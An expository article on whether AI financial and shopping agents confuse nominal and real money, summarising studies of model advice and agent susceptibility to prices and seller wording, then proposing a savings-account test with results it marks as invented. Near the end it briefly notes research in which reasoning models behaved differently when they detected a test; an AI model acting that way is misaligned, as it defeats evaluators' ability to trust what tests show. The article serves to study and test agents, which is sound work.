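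Small decisions that nobody reviews can add up. A man tells his agent to move $500 into savings every month. After ten years of 3% inflation, each transfer buys what $372 bought at the start, so he is saving about a quarter less in real terms. If he had made the transfers himself, he might have noticed that his pay had risen and the transfers had not. In shopping, random errors partly cancel out over many purchases, but errors in one direction accumulate. An agent that overpays by 2% on $1,000 of household purchases a month costs its user $240 a year, although no single purchase looks wrong.

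Review by the principal is an incomplete safeguard because she may be prone to money illusion herself. Suppose inflation is 4%, and the agent recommends a bond that pays 1% above inflation instead of a deposit that pays 4%. The deposit earns nothing in real terms, but if the agent shows her only the figures "1%" and "4%", she may overrule the agent and choose the deposit.

Buecheler and colleagues note that people increasingly ask language models to browse, compare products and buy for them.

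### Advice over a simulated lifetime

*AI Financial Advice*, by Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), is the largest study of what models tell ordinary people to do with their money. The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to write three prompts for an AI adviser: a description of their finances, a request for spending advice, and a request for investment advice. They kept the prompts of 952 people. Most prompts were short. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

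The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who follow the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year from age 22 until they die, at 90 at the latest. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. Note the person's age, income, job status and savings.
2. Draw a prompt at random from survey respondents in a similar situation, and replace the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
3. Ask GPT-5.2 for advice in at most 200 words.
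4. Have a smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, convert the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. Draw random changes in the person's job, income and investment returns, and start the next year.

One simulated 26-year-old had $24,380 in savings and an income of $62,223 after tax. GPT-5.2 suggested an emergency fund, automatic investments of perhaps 15–25% of gross pay, and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converted this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for safe assets.

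Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of how people should save. Under this theory, people should save while they earn and draw on their savings in retirement or after losing a job. They should also own a broad mix of stocks, usually reducing the share of their savings in stocks as they age.

The advice would move most people closer to the theory. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and stocks made up about 30% of the average respondent's savings. Nearly all the simulated people owned stocks, and their stock share was up to 40 percentage points higher than that of respondents of the same age. In every age group, more than 20% of respondents had less than $10,000 in savings, but nearly all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

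Much of this improvement depends on people following the advice for decades. When the researchers applied it only once, to the respondents' actual finances, stock ownership rose by 5 to 10 percentage points and the average stock share by about 5. The study also didn't observe whether anyone would follow the advice. This matters less for an agent with permission to invest, because it carries out its own advice.

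### Rules of thumb and better prompts

The specific recommendations relied on simple rules. About 31% of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. More than 98% of the recommended withdrawals in retirement were at or below 4% of savings, a limit that many human advisers also use. When simulated people lost their jobs and about half their income, GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about as much, even though they had savings for such an emergency. Under the theory, their spending would hardly have fallen.

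The advice also implied unusual patience. Economists describe patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to spending next year relative to the same spending this year. It is normally a little below 1. The value that best fitted GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034, so spending at age 60 would count about 2.7 times as much as the same spending at age 30. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the model may recommend extra saving because people tend to save less than they are told to. That reason would not apply to an agent that makes the transfers itself.

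For comparison, the researchers wrote a structured prompt in which they gave the person's full finances and the expected returns, and instructed the model to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in life-cycle planning. The table shows results from Choukhmane and colleagues' March 2026 version.

| Measure | People's own prompts | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Saving rates at multiples of 10% | 30.7% | 14.6% |
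| Retirement withdrawals at or below 4% of savings | 98.1% | 8.8% |
| Change in stock share for each point of drift | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The structured prompt also lowered the discount factor to 0.99 and reduced the cut in spending after a job loss. When the researchers added all the financial details to people's own prompts, the advice stayed much the same. The improvement came mainly from the rest of the structured prompt, such as the stated assumptions and the reference to life-cycle planning. An agent that can look up missing figures in its principal's accounts may therefore not do as well as one given the structured prompt.

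The last row of the table concerns failing to rebalance, a habit that people share. If rising prices lift stocks from 60% to 65% of someone's savings, she has to sell some to return to 60%. Research on household portfolios that Choukhmane and colleagues cite suggests that people undo about half of such drift. GPT-5.2's advice undid none of it under either prompt, so following it would leave roughly twice as much drift in place. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different populations. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and seldom told them to rearrange what they already had.

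### Different prompts, different wealth

Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with prompts from one group of respondents at a time to find out how much the prompts matter. Jobs, incomes and investment returns stayed the same, so any difference came from what people had written and how the model responded.

Average wealth at age 60 was 4.1% lower with women's prompts than with men's, and also 4.1% lower with prompts from people who did poorly on a test of financial knowledge. In both cases this was mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer stocks. Wealth was 5.7% lower with prompts from people who had never used AI for financial advice, because GPT-5.2 told them to save less.

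To separate two causes of the difference between men and women, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. With the same label, prompts by women led to a share of risky assets 0.92 percentage points lower than prompts by men. The label "woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points. About two thirds of the difference came from what people wrote, and one third from the model treating the same request differently based on the label.

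The way a principal describes her situation can affect the result even when her situation is the same. It is less clear whether the advice passes on a bias, because someone who writes cautiously may really want less risk, and the study doesn't compare the gaps between groups with the gaps those groups would have had without advice.

### A simulation without inflation

The study does not test money illusion, because its simulated economy has no inflation. All results are in 2025 dollars. A simulated 60-year-old has lived through 38 years of constant prices, so a plan to save $500 a month never loses value, and an adviser who confused nominal with real values would do no harm.

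The survey respondents wrote about ordinary dollars and often gave no inflation rate. The structured prompt was more precise, stating that safe savings earn "2.0% real return annually". But according to the appendix of the March version, Choukhmane and colleagues chose 2% to match the average yield on one-year US government debt from 2015 to 2025. That yield is nominal, and prices rose during those years, so the real return was lower.

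They then subtracted the same 2% from an inflation-adjusted return on stocks, which gave stocks an advantage of 6.4 points a year over safe savings. If inflation had averaged 2%, safe savings would have earned roughly nothing in real terms, and the advantage of stocks would have been about 8.4 points. This probably doesn't weaken the main finding, since a larger advantage would give people more reason to own stocks. But it shows how easily a nominal rate can be labeled "real" in a prompt, where a model has little basis for detecting the error.

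In the March version, GPT-5.2 sometimes suggested protection against inflation without being asked. It mentioned Series I bonds, US savings bonds whose interest rises with inflation, in 8% of its answers, although none of the respondents had mentioned them.

In the other result, prompts that mentioned the wider economy, typically worries about inflation or a recession, raised the recommended saving rate by about 4 percentage points and lowered the stock share by about 2 for otherwise similar people. This makes sense for someone who fears a recession and wants a larger reserve. For someone who fears inflation, a shift from stocks to a savings account could be a mistake, because inflation directly reduces what a bank balance can buy. The researchers counted both worries in one category, so we can't tell how GPT-5.2 responded to fear of inflation alone.

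In the Danish study by Stephens and Tyran, people with above-average money illusion held less of their wealth in property and stocks and probably earned lower returns. Advice to own more stocks would reduce that cost, whatever made a person cautious. But we can't count this as a correction of money illusion, because nobody measured how prone the survey respondents were to it.

### Agents that prefer the lower price

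A shopping agent must also compare amounts of money, usually several times per purchase. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, all now old, on a copy of an online shop. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to add "the best product" to the cart. The researchers could change what the agent saw, including prices, ratings and a short persuasive line under the product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!"

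The main experiment used 50 pairs of products whose prices differed by at most 50%. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that an agent or a person chose a product. The averages over all 17 models are calculated from the published results.

| Chooser | Lower price, ratings as listed | Lower price, equal ratings | Persuasive line, ratings as listed |
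|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 |
| Average of 17 models | 21.6 | 48.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most agents preferred the cheaper product, and for most the preference was much stronger when the ratings were equal. The preference vanished when Cherep and colleagues also made the prices equal, so the agents had responded to the price itself rather than to some other feature of cheap products. GPT-4.1 Nano nearly always chose the product it saw first, regardless of price.

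This pull is not money illusion. Both prices are in the same currency on the same day, so the product with the lower nominal price also has the lower real price. It is not clearly a bias either, because many principals would want the cheaper of two similar products with equal ratings. The people in the study may have cared about features that the agents ignored, or may have paid little attention. There were only 30 of them, so their preference for lower prices could be due to chance.

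A principal should worry more that the size of the price difference mattered little. In a further experiment with a wider range of prices, the agents responded to whether a product was clearly cheaper, and additional savings had only a modest effect. Such an agent might give up a much better product to save a few dollars, then pass up a large saving on the next purchase because of a slightly better rating. In the experiments by Sasaki and colleagues, the models that compared lengths also seemed to rely more on which number was larger than on how much larger it was.

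Such a rule fails when the lower price buys less. Suppose a shop sells 250 g of coffee for $6 and 1 kg for $20. The small pack costs $24 a kilo, so an agent that simply prefers the lower price will pay 20% more per kilo. Cherep and colleagues could not measure how often this happens, because they removed products whose titles mentioned quantities or multi-packs to keep the comparisons simple.

The closest thing to a discount that the researchers tested was the line "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", which halves the price per item for a buyer who wants two. It raised the chance of a purchase by about 42 percentage points for groceries and other consumables, and by 37 points for durable goods such as mirrors and cameras. The agents responded almost as strongly to the offer on durable goods, even though most people have far less use for a second mirror than for a second box of cookies. Accepting the offer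 can still be sensible when the prices are otherwise equal, because a second camera is worth something.

### A mild preference becomes a rule

In these trials the agents knew nothing about the user. Cherep and colleagues then gave six of the models one sentence about the user's preferences, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user is willing to pay more for a better product." The agents now chose mostly by whatever the sentence mentioned, and other features of the products lost most of their influence.

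This suggests how a request could enlarge a bias. A woman who has just seen her grocery bill rise might tell her agent that she needs to watch her spending, even though her pay has risen as much as prices. Shopping alone, she would perhaps buy a cheaper brand now and then, but her agent might choose the cheapest product every time. This is a conjecture, because no human participants in the experiment gave or received such instructions.

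The persuasive lines provide better evidence on delegation. When a person asks only for the best product, the agent makes the whole choice, so its response to a line can be compared with that of people who shop for themselves. By this measure, delegating to Claude Sonnet 4 would make the response almost four times as large as the human one, and delegating to Llama 4 Maverick would nearly remove it.

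Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. But in their detailed results for persuasive lines, eight of the 17 models responded more strongly than people and nine responded less strongly. The human figure is also imprecise, and some of the lines carry useful information. The most effective line said that the review site Wirecutter had made the product its top pick, which is a good reason to buy it if true. The results therefore show that an agent can strengthen or weaken its principal's response to a seller's wording, depending on the model, but they don't show that the response is a bias.

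### What a seller's sentence is worth

How often a sentence changes a choice is a poor predictor of how much it costs the buyer. The table compares the two for GPT-4o's choices of headphones. The cost is the price premium that offsets the sentence's effect, the measure used by Buecheler and colleagues.

| Sentence | Chosen at equal prices | Price premium |
|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
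| Printed serial number on the housing | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (the other product: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

At equal prices, the claim about sales and the remark about the serial number had similar effects on choices, but a seller could charge about $17 more for a $130 pair of headphones with the first and less than $3 more with the second. The sentence about buyers who keep the headphones won fewer choices than the one about low stock, yet it was worth about fourteen times as much. Frame shifts also don't measure how much money is lost. A shift of 20 points might cost principals a few cents or a large part of their savings, depending on what they give up when they switch.

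Some of this influence is reasonable. A recommendation by "coffee experts" was worth 21.6% on a coffee machine and one by "audio experts" only 1.9%, so GPT-4o took the experts' relevance into account. Buecheler and colleagues had no human participants, so we can't say whether GPT-4o amplifies or corrects the response of the people it shops for.

The audit also shows that some agents often fail to choose the lower price. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o chose the more expensive one in 1% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 35%, and Amazon's small Nova Micro in 44%. At that rate, a person using Nova Micro would pay an average of 4.4% more than necessary. For the same model, being listed first offset a price premium of more than 80%, which gives the owner of a shopping site an easy way to steer purchases.

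Neither shopping study tested a crossed-out former price, a percentage discount or a price per kilo. These are the parts of a product page where nominal and real prices are most likely to differ. Suppose a principal tells her agent to reorder her usual coffee as long as it costs no more than $5, and the maker shrinks the pack from 500 g to 450 g without changing the price. The coffee now costs 11% more per kilo. An agent that checks only the nominal price will keep buying it, and the principal has one fewer chance to notice the change because she no longer picks up the pack in a shop.

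## How to test an agent for nominal framing errors

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether an agent allowed to move money confuses nominal and real values. A researcher could build one around a choice between two savings accounts, starting with a written question and ending with an agent that opens one of them.

### Two accounts and three frames

Suppose a saver has $10,000 and prices will rise 8% over the coming year. Account A pays 6%. Account B raises the balance in line with prices and then adds 1%.

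| Account | Balance after a year | What it buys, in today's dollars | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,600 | $9,815 | −1.9% |
| B | $10,908 | $10,100 | +1.0% |

Choosing account A would cost the saver $285 in today's money.

Account B also ends with the larger nominal balance, so an agent that picks account A hasn't simply chosen the larger sum. It has more likely compared the advertised rates, 6% and 1%, and overlooked that the 1% comes on top of inflation. To detect money illusion itself, the researcher should also ask whether the money in account A will buy more or less in a year than it does today. The balance grows by $600, so an agent that goes by the nominal figure will answer "more".

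Every version of the choice states the same facts. Only one added sentence differs.

| Frame | Added sentence |
|---|---|
| Nominal | Account A guarantees a gain of $600, while the gain on account B depends on inflation. |
| Real | Account B guarantees that your money will buy 1% more, while what account A's balance will buy depends on inflation. |
| Neutral | Both accounts are open to new customers. |

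*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), a study of gain-loss framing in high-stakes advice, also varies only the framing sentence. The nominal and real sentences add no information here, because the reader can calculate everything in them from the two rates and the 8% inflation. If the prompt left out the inflation rate, choosing account A could be reasonable, since it pays more than account B whenever prices rise by less than about 5%.

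### What should stay the same

To test unit framing, the researcher can rewrite the choice in an invented currency. In one version, the saver has 10,000 crowns and earns 40,000 a year, and a loaf of bread costs 3. In the other, all these sums are 100 times larger. By the invariance standard, the choice should be the same in both versions. Multiplying only the deposit would make the saver richer, which might give her good reason to choose differently.

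An invented currency is safer than a real one, whose name might suggest a particular country's inflation rate. If the researcher uses real currencies, all prompts should be in the same language, because Cedro and colleagues found that changing only the language could greatly change how models value money.

The agent doesn't have to convert anything in these versions. A harder version would give account A's interest as 60,000 cents and account B's as $908, so the smaller payment has the larger number.

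The test also needs cases where the answer should change. Otherwise, an agent that always chose the indexed account would get a perfect score.

| Change to the question | Correct choice | Real returns of A and B | Sums of money in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | −1.9% and +1.0% | As in the original |
| Different frame | B | Same | Same |
| All sums multiplied by 100 | B | Same | 100 times larger |
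| Inflation of 3% instead of 8% | A | +2.9% and +1.0% | Recalculated |

In some control cases, the agent should use the nominal figure. Suppose the saver must repay a fixed debt of $10,500 in a year and asks whether the money in account A will cover it. It will, because the balance will be $10,600 and inflation doesn't change the debt. An agent that adjusts the balance to $9,815 and answers "no" has overcorrected for inflation.

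### The frame shift in invented results

The following results are invented. They show how often three models chose account A, with 400 runs for each percentage.

| Model | Nominal frame | Neutral frame | Real frame | Frame shift, nominal to real | Neutral frame, 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 12% | 4% | 26 points | 94% |
| Y | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 3% |
| Z | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0 points | 55% |
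| Correct answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 100% |

Model X usually chooses well, but the wording affects its answers. Model Y chooses correctly until inflation falls to 3%, when it still picks the indexed account and costs the saver $191 in today's money. Like Model Y, Model Z has no frame shift, but it is wrong almost half the time. It may mostly be choosing whichever account comes first, which the researcher could check by swapping the order.

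The average frame shift across the three models is about 9 points, which doesn't describe any of them, so the researcher should publish the results for each model.

Account B is so clearly better that a strong model may choose it every time. To find smaller framing effects, the researcher can raise account A's rate in steps from 6% to 12%. A model that calculates correctly will switch to account A at about 9.1%, whatever the frame. If a model switches at 7.5% under the nominal frame, the wording makes it accept 1.6 percentage points less interest, or about $160 a year on $10,000.

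### New questions and unnamed biases

Contamination is a serious problem for any test based on a famous survey. Some of the models that Ciganovic and colleagues tested recognised the questions. Changing the story helps, but Bose (2026) shows in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* that it may not be enough.

Bose tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the well-known framing problem about a disease outbreak and on a new problem about a logistics failure that has the same structure. Some prompts named the psychological effect, while others presented the problem as a routine task. The table shows how much more often the model chose the certain option when the prompt described gains instead of losses.

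| Problem | Routine task | Effect named |
|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 2 points | 62 points |
| Logistics failure | 2 points | 79 points |

The model showed the human bias only when the prompt named it, even with the new story. It may have been imitating how people respond in framing experiments. A test of nominal framing should therefore never mention money illusion, and the researcher should record whether the model's response does. Bose used only one story of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 points may come from the particular stories. In the routine versions, the model chose the certain option nearly every time under both frames, which could hide a small framing effect.

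Completely invented subject matter creates a different problem. Bose found no anchoring on facts the model knew, but an anchoring index of about 0.95 on invented quantities. As Bose points out, the anchor was the only information available about these quantities, so relying on it may have been reasonable. Ordinary products with new names, dates and amounts are better for a test of money illusion.

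A program can produce such questions in large numbers. In *STEER-ME*, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) started with handwritten economics questions that had blanks for the numbers. A language model rewrote them for subjects such as sport and medicine, and a program filled in random numbers and calculated the correct answers. In spot checks, the researchers judged 99.88% of the rewritten templates valid. A model couldn't memorise the answers to questions generated after its training ended, though it could still learn the general pattern from published templates.

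### When a model solves an easier problem

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models, all now old, and found that they often solved an easier problem than the one they were given. In one type of question, a person receives income over two years and wants to spread spending evenly. In 36.2% of its wrong answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated both years' income as if it all arrived after one year.

A similar mistake with inflation could be expensive. If account A pays 6% a year for five years while prices rise 8% a year, its balance loses about 9% of its purchasing power. An agent that adjusted the final balance for only one year of inflation would report a gain of 24%.

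In another type of question, a buyer wants the cheapest way to reach a given level of satisfaction. Many models instead worked out how to get the most satisfaction from a given budget, a more familiar textbook exercise. This mistake accounted for 51.2% of GPT-4o's wrong answers but only 23.4% of the smaller GPT-4o mini's. Raman and colleagues warn that such near misses from more sophisticated models can look correct to a user who can't check them.

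The numbers in a test should therefore make common shortcuts fail. Subtracting inflation, for example, leads to the right choice between the original accounts. It would lead to the wrong choice if inflation were 40%, account A paid 44% and account B paid a real return of 3%. Account A's real return would look like 4% but actually be 2.9%.

Multiple-choice options can also hide a lack of understanding. When Raman and colleagues asked how much a company should produce or invest to maximise its profit, models often plugged each option into the formula instead of solving the problem. GPT-4o chose correctly 33.2% of the time if it saw the options while reasoning and 27.1% if it saw them only afterwards. Guessing would have given 25%. When models had to write their own answer, none got more than 10% right. So a researcher should ask the model to calculate both real returns before it sees a list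 of possible answers.

### Scoring and answer formats

The researcher should score questions about value, choice and prediction separately, because a model can improve on one type and get worse on another, as Bini and colleagues found with beliefs and preferences.

| Type | Example | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Will account A's balance buy more or less in a year? | Any answer but "less" |
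| Choice with certain inflation | Which account should the saver open? | Choosing account A |
| Choice with uncertain inflation | The same question, if inflation could be 3% or 8% | A different choice under a different frame |
| Prediction | Which account will most savers choose? | A mismatch with what savers actually choose |

Scoring the prediction requires data on real savers, since they may be under money illusion themselves.

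The required answer format can change a model's decisions. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 25 decisions about dividing 100 points between two accounts with different payoffs. They scored each model's consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means a single set of preferences could explain all its choices. The table shows the results for choices under risk.

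| Model | One open question at a time | Multiple choice | All 25 decisions in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.739 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.853 | 0.841 |

In this task, the format mattered only for the two small models. But in a second study, on games about sharing money and taking risks, switching to multiple choice significantly changed 55% of the decisions that Wang and colleagues compared, including some by the larger models. A test of a shopping agent should therefore use the format the agent will use to make its decisions.

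Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use a model's default settings, avoid giving it a persona unless the study requires one, and report how many answers were invalid. Bose's results support the warning about personas. Telling gpt-oss-120b in one sentence that it was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others changed the framing effect in the labelled disease problem from 62 points to −32.

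Invalid answers can also be informative. Bose's software at first didn't recognise curly apostrophes, so it counted refusals as formatting errors and hid the main finding of one experiment. In the savings test, an agent might reply that it needs to know about the saver's debts. That is sensible if inflation is uncertain, so the researcher should record such replies in a separate category.

### How many runs are enough?

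A model can give different answers to the same prompt. In Wadi and Fredette's experiment, the prices one small Llama model offered for paper towels had a standard deviation equal to 44% of their mean, even without an anchor, so a single answer would have been weak evidence of what that model typically offered.

If a model's true rate of choosing account A is 50%, the 95% margin of error is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / number of runs)

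This gives a margin of about 31 percentage points for 10 runs, 10 points for 100 and 5 points for 400. A frame shift is the difference between two such estimates, so its margin is about 1.4 times as large, or about 7 points with 400 runs per frame.

The researcher can also choose the smallest frame shift worth finding and calculate how many runs are needed to detect it. For rates near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 10 percentage points requires about 390 runs per frame, while a shift of 5 points requires about 1,560. In their May 2025 draft, Wang and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation and count each prompt with a fresh memory as one observation.

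That way of counting works for a conclusion about one prompt. A conclusion about savings decisions in general requires many stories, because answers to the same story tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between such answers is 0.5, then 400 runs of one story provide as much information for the general conclusion as two independent answers, while ten runs of each of 40 stories provide as much as 73.

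### One of 2,430 possible experiments

Enough runs won't help if a researcher tries many versions of a test and publishes only the one with the most striking result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, demonstrates the problem with an experiment on anchoring that combined:

- nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families
- three types of system prompt (a human-like persona, an incentive, or neither)
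- three distances for the anchor
- three ways of presenting the anchor
- five estimation questions
- two rules for outliers (keep them or remove them)

These choices give 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions of the experiment, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen. The anchoring index ranged from below 0 to above 1, while human studies typically find 0.3 to 0.6. By choosing what to report, a researcher could have concluded that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. The researcher could even have picked three models from different families that happened to agree, which would have looked like confirmation of the result.

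However, the range overstates how much the estimates depend on arbitrary decisions. Some of the variation reflects real differences between models. The highest and lowest of 2,430 estimates would also lie far apart by chance, even if the true effect were always the same. Vaccaro presents the experiment as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in language models is real.

Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before collecting data. For the savings test, the researcher would list the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the number of runs and how refusals will be handled. The researcher would also disclose any earlier trials and promise to report the results for every frame and every model.

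Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs worsen the problem preregistration addresses, because a researcher can easily try hundreds of versions without anyone knowing. This seems right, and publishing the code isn't a full substitute for preregistration, since it reveals only the version the researcher kept.

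It is harder to stop someone from experimenting first and registering afterwards. Vaccaro's template has researchers disclose their trial runs, but readers have to take their word for it. The savings test allows a stronger safeguard: after the researcher registers the plan, a program can generate new stories and numbers, and only the answers to those count. A wording that worked on the old stories by luck would probably fail on the new ones.

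### From answers to actions

An agent can answer every written question correctly and still lose its principal's money, for instance by looking up the wrong inflation rate. To test for this, the researcher can give the agent $10,000 in play money, a calculator and access to a simulated bank. The principal asks the agent to put the money where it will be able to buy the most after a year.

The bank's pages describe the accounts in one of the three frames but don't state the inflation rate. The agent has to find it on a copy of a central bank's website, which lists last month's price rise, last year's inflation and a forecast of 8% for the coming year. It then has to open an account and transfer the money. The score is the amount the principal loses:

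real loss = real value of the best possible balance − real value of the actual balance

If inflation turns out to be 8%, choosing account A over account B costs $285 in today's money. An agent that chooses account B but never completes the transfer does worse, and a test that checks only the choice would miss this failure. The money stays in a current account that pays no interest, where it will buy what $9,259 buys today, $841 less than it would have in account B.

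To find out why an agent loses money, the researcher can repeat the test with more help each time. These results are also invented:

| What the agent receives | Average real loss |
|---|---|
| The bank's pages, the central bank's website and a calculator | $110 |
| The same, plus the correct inflation rate | $70 |
| The same, plus the real return of each account | $10 |

In this example, $40 of the loss comes from not finding the right inflation rate and $60 from not using it properly. The last $10 must have another cause, such as mistakes in placing the order. A better search tool would remove only the $40.

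The researcher should also compare the loss across frames. If this agent lost $180 under the bank's nominal frame and $40 under its real one, the wording alone would cost the agent's principal $140.

### People with and without the agent

*AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Eric Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that AI agents respond much more strongly than people to small changes in how options are presented. This comparison doesn't show how agents change their users' decisions, so the savings test also needs to compare people who decide alone with similar people who decide with an agent.

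Suppose 40% of people deciding alone choose account A under the nominal frame and 20% under the real one, while with an agent the figures are 12% and 8%. The frame shift falls from 20 points to 4, so the agent corrects most of the bias. If each percentage comes from 400 people, the margin of error on this 16-point reduction is about 7.5 points.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, ran a similar comparison for other biases with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). It compared people who had no help with people who had to consult an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

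| Bias | What BIT varied | Effect without AI | Effect with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Whether a club had already paid $300 or $30 for a meeting room | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Whether a taxi driver's usually better route had just led to a missed flight | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Whether a random number was 100 or 50,000 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |

The first two rows show how much more often people stayed with the paid-for room or switched to the worse route. The last row shows the change in people's median estimate of daily births in the United States. The assistant may have reduced anchoring by telling people the answer, which would not help with a question with no known answer.

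The assistant made one bias worse. BIT offered a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Some people also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price. The decoy hardly affected people who decided alone, but it made those with the assistant more likely to choose the expensive subscription. In user tests, the assistant correctly explained how a decoy works and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

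In BIT's study, 94% of the people without AI finished the survey, compared with 70% of those who had to use the assistant. If impatient people were more likely to quit and also more prone to bias, the assistant would look more helpful than it was. The assistant took up to ten seconds to reply, so a savings experiment could make the people without an agent wait just as long. Paying participants according to the real value of their final balance would also give them a reason to take the choice seriously.

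### Tests and field records

An artificial test may be a poor guide to how agents behave in everyday use. Real users write vague requests, own more than one account and don't state the inflation rate. An agent may also notice that the bank is fake, and Bose cites research in which reasoning models behaved differently when they detected a test.

The objection is a good reason not to treat the test's frame shift as an estimate of what people lose in practice. Records of real transactions are better for that because they can show how often agents compare savings accounts, what their users ask for and how much money is involved.

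But such records rarely show whether the wording caused a choice. Suppose customers of a bank that advertises in nominal terms hold more money in accounts like A. The advertising may have influenced their agents, or the bank may attract customers who like fixed rates. The records also don't show what the customers would have chosen without an agent. A researcher can answer both questions with a controlled test that randomly assigns who sees which frame and who gets an agent.

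The two methods work best together. A researcher could take real requests that users agree to share, remove personal details, and run each one under all three frames. A bank could also show customers' agents different but equally accurate descriptions of its accounts and compare which accounts they choose. The agents would be handling real money in ordinary use, with no simulated bank that they might recognise as a test.
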